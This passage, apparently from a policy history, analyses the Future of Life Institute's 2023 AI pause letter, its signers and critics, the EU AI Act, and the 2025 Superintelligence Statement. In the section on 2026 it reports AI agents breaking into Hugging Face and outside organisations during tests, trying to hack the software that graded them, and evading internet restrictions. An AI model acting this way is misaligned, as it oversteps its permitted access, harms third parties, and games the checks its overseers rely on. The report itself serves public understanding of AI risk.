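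FLI made its critics' work easier by publishing names that it hadn't checked. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that Altman, Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule appeared at the top of the list before the embargo ended. If Altman's signature had been real, the head of OpenAI would have been calling on his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre confirmed that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake. Someone had also signed as China's president, Xi Jinping, and misspelled "People's Republic". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, found his name on the list and said publicly that he didn't support the letter.

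FLI explained that people had shared the letter on social media while it was still under embargo, and that some had added names maliciously. It then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. In *FLI open letter*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one commenter estimated that confirming prominent signers by email would have delayed publishing their names by 6 to 48 hours. FLI had managed public signature lists for eight years by then and could have foreseen the problem.

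The total number of signatures on the pause letter is also uncertain. *Why They're Worried*, a study of the signers, reported over 50,000 within two months (Struckman and Kupiec 2023). FLI's page shows 31,810, and Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* describes a copy that shows 33,705. The largest figure probably included names that FLI had not yet verified.

### Why experts signed the pause letter

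Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wrote their study for a course at MIT, and it was not peer-reviewed. They emailed 143 early signers, made up of the first hundred with public addresses and nearly all those from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer had expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi of Rice University disagreed with "almost every line". One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole text.

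The signatories wanted to be heard. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was addressing regulators because he thought a thousand signatures would change nothing by themselves. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave predictably in new situations, would have been happy with public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

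Most of the signatories interviewed did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Job losses came up in most interviews. The signatories also worried about misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, voice-cloning fraud, the power of a few large companies, and the treatment of the low-paid workers who label data and moderate content. DAIR also objected to the concentration of power and the exploitation of workers, so some experts signed FLI's letter for much the same reasons its fiercest critics gave for rejecting it.

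They all thought that AI development was moving too fast and shouldn't be left entirely to the market, but they disagreed about what to do. Perilli didn't want OpenAI to stop its work, whereas James Koppel, who feared extinction, thought that nobody could safely develop a system more powerful than GPT-4.

The 37 people who chose to answer can't represent the tens of thousands who signed, and the interviewees approved how the study portrayed them. But the early signers were largely experts whom FLI had recruited personally, and they gave the letter its authority. If their answers are typical, the number of signatures is a much better measure of how many people were worried about AI than of how many wanted a pause. FLI conceded in the FAQs that not all its signatories fully agreed with it. Accepting loose agreement made the list longer, but it also meant that a company deciding whether to pause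 faced no united group insisting that it do so.

### Present harms, exaggerated dangers and a pause too short

The first work cited in the pause letter is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that strings likely words together without understanding them. In DAIR's 31 March statement, the four welcomed some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. They were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and holding them accountable for what their products do.

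They also claimed that the letter addressed none of the harms that AI was already causing. That overstates the case, because signers asked about propaganda, called for liability, and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". But the letter doesn't mention exploited workers or companies taking other people's work as training data, the harms DAIR listed first. FLI replied that concern about present harms was compatible with concern about future ones, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for arms control.

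Reuters reported that four experts also expressed concern after the letter cited their work. Tegmark's answer to them was less convincing. He said that citing someone meant only that they endorsed that sentence. But the sentence that cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns of AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence", a description that Emily Bender and her co-authors reject. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cites, objected that AI could worsen the dangers of climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who is also cited, stood by the letter.

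Other critics thought the danger itself was exaggerated. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, called the letter's dangers "sci-fi" in the title of their response. FLI answered that no known law of nature prevents AI from matching people at almost any task, but admitted that it might be wrong about how soon AI would do so.

In June 2023 the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to that editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Koppel reasoned similarly when he told Struckman and Kupiec that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be reason enough not to build such AI. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of 80 million. But the argument depends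 on a probability that nobody can measure, and it doesn't show that a six-month pause would lower that probability. The loss-of-control incident at OpenAI that FLI publicised in August 2026 has made the underlying worry harder to dismiss as science fiction, though a temporary loss of control is far from extinction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in Time that the letter didn't go far enough and that the pause should be indefinite. He thought researchers might need decades to learn how to make a highly intelligent system share human aims, and that one without them could kill everyone. If he is right, six months would achieve almost nothing. FLI acknowledged that its proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped that a pause would build the political will for them. Its condition about confidence in safety also comes close to Yudkowsky's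 position. The six-month figure makes more sense as an estimate of what companies might accept than of how long the work would take.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Mitchell and her co-authors feared that talk of hypothetical dangers distracts from harm already happening. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this idea on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

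The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

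The headlines about catastrophe made people take catastrophe more seriously, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses also rose, by 0.18 points. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

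One result from the second experiment does suggest distraction. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some striking results by chance, so they adjusted for the number of tests. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The effect disappeared in the third, larger experiment, where the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and not statistically significant. People in all the groups also still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

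The experiments are good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least in the short run. Participants saw a handful of headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the public debate lasted for months. The experiments also don't show whether legislators, journalists and funders are distracted. A reader can worry about both kinds of risk, but parliamentary committees have a fixed number of hearings and newspapers have limited front-page space, so one risk can crowd out the other. Testing whether this happened would require tracking hearings, articles and grants before and after the pause letter.

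Even if extinction warnings don't distract people, they may be poor at getting them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations and have a professional interest in finding messages that work, but their advice fits the ratings Hoes and Gilardi collected and what many of the pause letter's signers told Struckman and Kupiec.

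## What followed the pause letter

No AI laboratory announced the six-month pause requested in FLI's March 2023 letter. Half a year later, MIT Technology Review (2023) wrote that the pause "didn't happen, obviously". In *The Pause Letter*, his review of the first year, Aguirre (2024) conceded that the companies had "if anything" sped up.

### Testing the GPT-4 threshold

The models released in 2023 make the year look more like a pause than it was. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, no company released a model "more powerful than GPT-4" during the six months of the proposed pause. GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024, five months after the pause would have ended.

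But the signers wanted companies to stop training such models, and training ends long before release. Sam Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that OpenAI had waited more than six months between training GPT-4 and deploying it. A rival model that appeared in early 2024 was therefore probably in training during 2023. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed in a keynote that the company's next-generation model, Gemini, was "still in training" (Google, 2023). He spoke on 10 May, seven weeks after the date on the letter (Manyika and Dean, 2023, *Google Research at I/O 2023*).

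Whether Gemini exceeded FLI's limit depends on how one measures a model's power. FLI had suggested total training computation as a proxy, and Epoch AI has estimated it for the models concerned.

| Model | Release | Capabilities Index score (90% interval) | Estimated training computation, in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | February 2024 | No score | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
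| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 (122.1 to 128.9) | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest version, used about 2.4 times as much computation as GPT-4, while Claude 3 Opus used about three-quarters as much. A regulator who judged models by computation would have stopped Google but not Anthropic, even though Anthropic's model later scored higher than GPT-4 on the index.

Neither measure is precise enough to settle a close case. Epoch AI labels all three computation figures as low-precision, and it inferred the one for Claude 3 Opus from the model's test results, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. On the index, Claude 3 Opus led by only 0.3 points, and the intervals overlap almost entirely. In Epoch AI's published scores, the first models to score above GPT-4's whole interval were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A company accused of breaking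 the pause could therefore have disputed for a year and a half whether its model was more powerful than GPT-4.

GPT-4's long lead mostly reflects how far ahead OpenAI was. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* attributes it to the time rival laboratories needed to catch up, and notes that the lead has since changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. FLI had set its threshold at a level only OpenAI had reached, so for months OpenAI's rivals had nothing to release that would have crossed it.

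### Governments take up the subject in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) credits the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and lists what had happened "since then", including hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. By the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre could add President Biden's executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries promised to cooperate on AI safety. Neither list shows that the letter caused these events, and a great deal else was happening that spring.

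Any of several other developments might have moved governments without FLI. ChatGPT had been spreading since November 2022, and politicians could try it themselves. In early May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He had not signed FLI's letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were touring capitals, and at the end of May they signed the one-sentence warning about extinction.

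It is hard to tell from polls how much the letter changed public opinion. The Pew Research Center found that 37 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 38 percent in December 2022 and 52 percent in August 2023. FLI's letter appeared between the last two polls, but those eight months also included GPT-4's release, Hinton's departure and most of ChatGPT's growth, and Pew did not ask the question in between. The letter more plausibly affected what pollsters asked, since they had little reason to ask about a pause until somebody prominent proposed one. Max Tegmark, interviewed in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), cited a new poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

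The best evidence that the letter affected lawmakers comes from Brussels. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published their own letter, which named FLI's as one of their reasons for writing. They found some of FLI's statements needlessly alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention, and they asked Biden and the president of the European Commission to convene a summit. Their interest in AI predated FLI's letter, which gave them an occasion to speak.

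The letter's connection to events in Washington is looser. Tegmark told Albergotti that after the letter "you started getting hearings in the Senate". At the best-known one, on 16 May, senators asked about the six-month moratorium, and Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, testified beside Altman. Altman repeated that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and added that it had no plans to start in the next six months. That was nearly what the signers had wanted from his company, though he presented it as OpenAI's existing schedule. ChatGPT did more than the letter to prompt the hearing. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened it with a recording of a speech written by ChatGPT and read in a clone of his voice.

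In October 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited FLI to one of his closed forums on AI. Tegmark attended, as did the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposes most of what FLI wants. The invitation is good evidence that Senate leaders took FLI seriously. The forums produced a policy roadmap but no law.

People close to the AI companies and people close to the pause campaign both helped shape the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and no published account separates their influence. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May and announced the summit in June. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), the British government aimed the event "specifically at frontier AI", a term that OpenAI, Meta and regulators typically used. But Ian Hogarth, whom the government chose to chair its AI taskforce, had signed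 the pause letter.

Officials sometimes named influences unrelated to the pause letter or the institute. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

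Axios judged that the letter had "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears", which seems about right. FLI made it respectable for a politician or a professor to ask whether AI development should slow down. There is much weaker evidence that the letter caused governments to do anything in particular.

### FLI's verdict and its critics'

Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his "key goal" was to make people feel safe discussing one, because many were anxious about AI but feared being called Luddites. His account is believable, since almost none of the signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed in 2023 had expected a pause either. It is also convenient, because it means he did not fail when his main demand was refused. The Future of Life Institute took the same line in its newsletter a year after the letter, admitting that the pause had not materialised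 and celebrating "an unbelievable amount of progress and momentum".

Some signers were less satisfied. Marcus told the Future of Life Institute that there had been "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". He pointed out that no new laws had passed and no major company had committed to disclosing what data it trained its models on.

FLI had appealed to the laboratories first, but by September it was asking governments to register large concentrations of computing power, audit powerful systems and license them before deployment. Tegmark compared this to how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. A company would have to show that its system was safe before deploying it, however long that took. The safety standard would then cause any delay, so nobody would need to persuade all the companies to stop on the same day. Aguirre described the change of strategy in 2024,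 writing that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside".

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had done damage. He accused its organisers of "virtue signaling" by claiming that only they truly cared about humanity, and told Axios that this "hurts the cause" because campaigners need credibility with the people who build AI. Hoffman was hardly neutral, since Inflection was competing with OpenAI and reported using 10²⁵ operations to train a model released later that year. But he had a point about needing credibility with developers, because FLI's plan depended on a few laboratory heads agreeing to stop together, and none of the most important ones signed.

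Critics also charged that the letter sped up the race, but the timing doesn't support this very well. They argued that calling GPT-4 a step towards minds that might replace humanity publicized OpenAI and told investors and governments that they couldn't risk being left out. DAIR's complaint about "AI hype" was similar. But Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the letter, and Musk had already registered his own AI company. Google had Gemini in training by early May, and a project of that size takes more than a few weeks to prepare. The letter may have added a little to the excitement, but the companies had enough other reasons to hurry.

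### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

FLI's most consequential work on frontier AI in these years was probably in Brussels, where it collected no signatures and received little press coverage. That work began well before the pause letter, with a 2020 letter to the European Commission and Tegmark's testimony in 2022.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended use. It placed strict duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and almost none on providers of spam filters. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so it fitted none of the categories. If a small firm built a hiring tool on such a model, the duties would have fallen on that firm, although only the model's developer could inspect or change the model. FLI argued that the law should apply to the developer.

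Drafts changed in that direction. Slovenia, which chaired the negotiations among member states, introduced the first passage on general-purpose AI in November 2021, but the passage mostly exempted such systems. The position that member states agreed on in December 2022 placed some requirements on them. The Parliament added more in June 2023, and the final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of their training material, which meets part of what DAIR had asked for. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and more than 30 other models exceed that threshold.

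General-purpose AI entered the drafts of the Act a year before ChatGPT appeared, so public excitement about chatbots can't explain why it was added. FLI had publicly asked for this specific change when few others outside the field were thinking about it. This supports FLI's claim that it helped shape the Act, and is much better evidence of influence than anything linking the pause letter to the Bletchley summit. ChatGPT probably explains why the later drafts were stricter.

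FLI was also one of many groups and individuals trying to influence the Act. In April 2023 more than 50 experts, including Timnit Gebru, urged the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI, so some of the pause letter's harshest critics were lobbying for the same thing as FLI. The companies opposed them. Time reported that OpenAI had argued to European officials in 2022 that GPT-3, then its model, was not in itself a high-risk system. As late as November 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The order of events can't show which of the Act's supporters persuaded the negotiators, or whether the chapter would have survived without FLI.

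The Act sets its threshold by computation, the measure FLI proposed in 2023 when people asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Other experts had also suggested this measure, and Biden's order used it with a higher threshold, so this is weak evidence that FLI influenced the Act. The pause letter called for training to stop above its limit, whereas the Act lets companies train models of any size if they fulfil extra duties above the threshold.

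The EU AI Act is weaker than a pause, but it binds companies. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and may help explain the updated safety frameworks that FLI recorded in its 2026 AI Safety Index. Many famous people signed the pause letter, but no company is known to have changed its practices because of their signatures.

### The idea returns in 2026

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter left open when to use them. This request was more modest than FLI's demand in March 2023 but very close to what Aguirre was asking for six months later, when he told FLI's readers that leaders needed the technical and legal means to halt development and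 that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now".

The signers also differed from those of FLI's letter, who included professors, celebrities and rivals of OpenAI. An employee who signs such a letter risks annoying their employer and, if the government acts on it, losing money.

Two months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the employees' phrase. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which he believed had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, during a test of their hacking ability in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the software that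 graded the agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is "legally challenging". The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* explains that the companies would need waivers from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. FLI had asked for such an agreement in 2023 without addressing this obstacle. The third step is an understanding with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

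Amodei mentioned FLI's letter only to distance himself from it. He linked to it as the origin of the idea of pausing, which he wrote "made little sense back then". He did not see what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying the risks of advanced AI in them was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". In his view, researchers can see how things go wrong in today's models, and an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

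This is a serious objection to the timing of the 2023 letter, but it answers only part of the case for it. The signers also wanted time to write safety rules, arrange audits and set up regulators. None of those tasks requires a dangerous model to experiment on, and they take years, as the AI Act did. If governments had created the means to slow AI development in 2023, the employees would not have needed to ask for them in 2026. But rules written then would have been based on guesses about systems nobody had seen, and a false alarm might have made people less likely to heed a second call.

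Both proposals rely on outside experts inside the companies and on commitments that others can verify. Amodei's suggestion that a model should pass checkpoints before its developer moves on resembles FLI's condition that companies build powerful systems only once they are confident the risks are manageable. He also raised the possibility of limiting training computation. But he added that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he avoided calling his proposal a pause. Perhaps Hoffman was right that the word "pause" had become an embarrassment in the industry, or perhaps Amodei just wanted something milder.

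Tegmark and Amodei differ most over China. In 2023 Tegmark told Albergotti that the problem of Chinese competition was "overhyped". He said the Communist Party fears losing control to a superintelligence as much as anyone and has cracked down harder on its technology companies than Washington has on its own. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express, sets a much stricter test for an agreement with China. It must be impossible to cheat on undetected, or so limited that cheating would not threaten a country's military survival.

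Altman, who had complained about the 2023 letter, now agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, who had not signed it either, thought Amodei's direction was correct. Musk, who had signed, posted "Dario is right". TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* quoted some critics who suspected that the proposed rules would protect Anthropic's lead and hold back smaller competitors. In 2023 people had accused Musk of wanting a pause so that he could catch up. A slowdown can benefit a company that is ahead or one that is behind, so the suspicion is worth considering in both cases, but it doesn't settle whether the risk is real.

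### Why some companies stopped training

AI companies did stop some training in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended for about two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, announced at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

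The sequence of events suggests that the incidents, more than FLI's letter, prompted these pauses. For more than three years after the letter, which had over 30,000 signatures, no leading company paused. Then agents broke into another company's systems, and within weeks OpenAI had stopped some of its training. Amodei, the executive who explained his reasons at greatest length, cited the incident and the speed of progress. The companies also had more ordinary motives, since an AI company whose models break into other companies' systems can expect lawsuits, investigations and worried customers.

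FLI could still have had an indirect effect, because it spent three years making the idea of a slowdown familiar, and people turn to familiar ideas in a crisis. The most likely route is through the employees, some of whom may have entered the field, or started to worry about it, during the debate of 2023. Someone could find out by asking them, as Struckman and Kupiec asked the signers of the earlier letter. Until then, the claim that FLI had this effect is reasonable but has little evidence.

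The pauses also fell well short of what FLI had asked for. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, while its rivals were free to carry on. The first pauses lasted weeks, and no outside body confirmed that training had stopped. In a statement on 24 September 2026, FLI called world leaders' appeals for pacing "welcome" but said the situation needed "practical solutions".

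## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

FLI's pause letter had asked companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, set no time limit. It consists of a short preamble and one 30-word sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the idea has "strong public buy-in". Within a year, lawmakers in London and Washington had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, though a separate campaign group, ControlAI, had a larger role in them than FLI did.

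### What the words leave open

A laboratory can pause voluntarily, but a prohibition needs an authority to impose it, and FLI did not name one. Tegmark told the Associated Press that he wanted to stigmatize the race to superintelligence until "the U.S. government just steps in", according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. He evidently had the US government in mind, although a US law alone would not stop a company in China.

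"Development" is the hardest word to apply. Companies train a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and use what they learn from one to design the next. If the word covers only the training run that produces a superintelligent model, nobody may recognise that run until it has finished. If it covers every step on the way, the prohibition would reach almost all frontier AI and much of the research behind it. FLI can't have meant that, because its launch press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), also calls for AI tools in health, energy and education. (FLI's website now dates the release to March 2026, five months after the launch.)

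FLI describes superintelligence in the preamble as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release uses "most" instead of "essentially all", which sets a lower bar. A system that beat every human at two-thirds of such tasks would qualify under the press release but not under the preamble. FLI lists no tasks and gives no margin for "significantly", so two testers could disagree in good faith about whether the same model qualifies.

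It is also unclear who would certify a scientific consensus. FLI had required 90 percent support for each of its Asilomar principles, but it set no such figure here. Because the consensus must be that the work "will be done safely", scientists would have to agree not only on a design but also on how the builders will behave, including under commercial pressure. In the Geneva weapons talks, the need for consensus lets a few objectors prevent a ban, whereas under FLI's wording a large enough minority of doubtful scientists could keep one in force indefinitely.

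"Strong public buy-in" might mean a favourable poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature. The relevant public might be the citizens of one country or everyone the technology would affect. A US poll that FLI released at the launch found that 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and 5 percent supported unregulated development. Hardin quotes Tegmark as concluding from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Some of that 95 percent may have had no opinion. FLI also left open whether the prohibition would return if the public or the scientists later changed their minds.

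### One training run under both texts

A hypothetical company plans to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Its engineers expect the model to beat GPT-4 on nearly every test and to write most ordinary software unaided, but not to match the best mathematicians or diplomats. The company also says publicly that it hopes to build superintelligence one day.

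Under the pause letter, the company would have had to wait six months, because the model would be more powerful than GPT-4 by any reasonable measure and its purpose would make no difference. The company could then have started, provided it also accepted the letter's vaguer condition about being confident in the model's safety.

The wording of the 2025 statement supports either allowing the training run or delaying it. The company could argue that it is not building a system that outperforms all humans at nearly everything. If a regulator accepted that, training could start the same day. A stricter regulator could answer that the run is a step towards the company's stated goal and therefore part of the "development" of superintelligence. The company would then have to wait until scientists and the public were satisfied, which might take decades.

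If the engineers have underestimated their model and it turns out to be superintelligent, the pause letter would at least have delayed it, because the letter's limit was far lower. The lenient regulator would discover the breach only after the system existed. Anyone who turned the statement into law would therefore have to set a limit well below superintelligence and decide how much ordinary AI to give up as a safety margin.

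### A shorter text than the pause letter

Critics of the pause letter had attacked its GPT-4 threshold, its six-month period and its footnotes. The 2025 statement is a single sentence that leaves out most of what they attacked. It sets no deadline, so it can't expire unmet as the pause did in September 2023, and it names no model, so it doesn't become dated when better models arrive.

The brevity also suits the purpose FLI gives in the preamble, to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. That doesn't require signers to agree on a regulator or a computation limit. Common knowledge here means that people share a view and know that others share it. A senator who is privately worried may keep quiet if she thinks she is alone, and a list of names can show her that she isn't. Tegmark had described his aim for the pause letter in much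 the same way.

The statement's supporters may not need to agree on what they oppose. In a comment FLI published with the launch, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI needs to "groom our kids" and "make zillions of dollars serving ads", and said this was what technology companies meant by superintelligence. But a prohibition on AI that outperforms all humans would not affect chatbots for children or AI-written advertising.

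FLI already had a model for a one-sentence statement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short to avoid disagreement among signatories, according to techyes' *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed.

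None of the three is known to have signed FLI's statement. Tegmark said he had written to the chief executives of all the major US developers without expecting them to sign, because they felt "an irresistible pressure to keep going". Their absence is easy to understand, because the head of an AI company can sign a sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, and regard his own company's safety research as part of the answer, but he can't endorse one that calls for a prohibition on what the company is trying to build. Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter, is not known to have signed the statement either.

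A forum post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, challenged Musk, Hassabis and Amodei to sign, since each had said he would slow down if he could or wished for more time. It called their insistence that companies could never coordinate "an awfully convenient belief". The challenge is fair up to a point, but someone can want a slower race without wanting to give scientists and the public a veto over building superintelligence. In July 2026 some senior executives did sign the milder "Pacing the Frontier" letter, as Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported. In 2025, the word "prohibition" probably deterred more of them than embarrassment about admitting the danger.

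### The signers and the count

Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, signed the statement, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More surprising signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan also signed, as did the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. "In the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds", Tegmark told the Associated Press.

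Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, may have been the most useful recruit. Opponents of a ban often argue that it would weaken the United States against China, and an admiral's support is a more credible response to that argument than an actor's. The signers FLI listed also included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who had something to lose by signing.

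Early reports counted over 700 signatories at the launch, and Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000. FLI claimed over 15,000 later the same day. FLI's October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gives the total in its text as "almost 65,000", about twice what the pause letter's page shows after several years. An undated copy of the statement's page shows 71,390, of which the online campaign group Ekō collected 5,000. The total had reportedly reached about 134,000 by March 2026, and FLI does not seem to have published a later count.

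Anyone could sign the statement, and FLI had more than 60,000 newsletter subscribers to invite, so the number of signatures reflects FLI's reach at least as much as expert opinion. Outlets from Fox to the Guardian covered the launch, but no major company changed its plans in response.

### Whether it is a ban, and whether it is hype

In a comment that Hardin includes, Stuart Russell answered people who found the demand too vague or too drastic. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", he wrote, calling it a proposal to require "adequate safety measures" for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. On this view, the exact boundary of superintelligence matters less because the developer has to show that its system is safe, as Tegmark had proposed in 2023.

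Russell's description fits the condition about scientific consensus but leaves out the one about the public. Voters might reject a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe, because it would take their jobs or because they disliked the idea, and under FLI's wording the prohibition would then stay in place. FLI didn't adopt Russell's milder description. Its newsletter headline used the word "ban", and Tegmark said at the launch that experts "want to ban it".

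Political demands usually come before legal definitions, as a campaigner can also reply, but FLI's campaign on autonomous weapons is a discouraging example. States at the Geneva talks did not agree on a description of autonomous weapons until September 2026, although such weapons already existed in some form, and armies kept developing them in the meantime.

Some researchers thought the statement added to the companies' hype. The Decoder reported a field divided between people who focus on existential risks and people who consider such warnings exaggerated or even strategic. The preamble does rely on what companies say about themselves, citing their "stated goal" of building superintelligence in the coming decade. SpaceDaily noted that Altman had said a month before the launch that superintelligence could arrive within five years. Such forecasts attract investors as well as frighten the public.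 Tegmark conceded that "there's a ton of stuff that's overhyped" but pointed out that AI had advanced faster over four years than most people had predicted.

If superintelligence were only a marketing term, companies would lose nothing from a ban on it, so their objections suggest that they don't see it that way. This argument holds only while the ban is a published statement that nobody enforces, because enforcement would impose large costs even if the forbidden system could never have been built.

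### What enforcement would take

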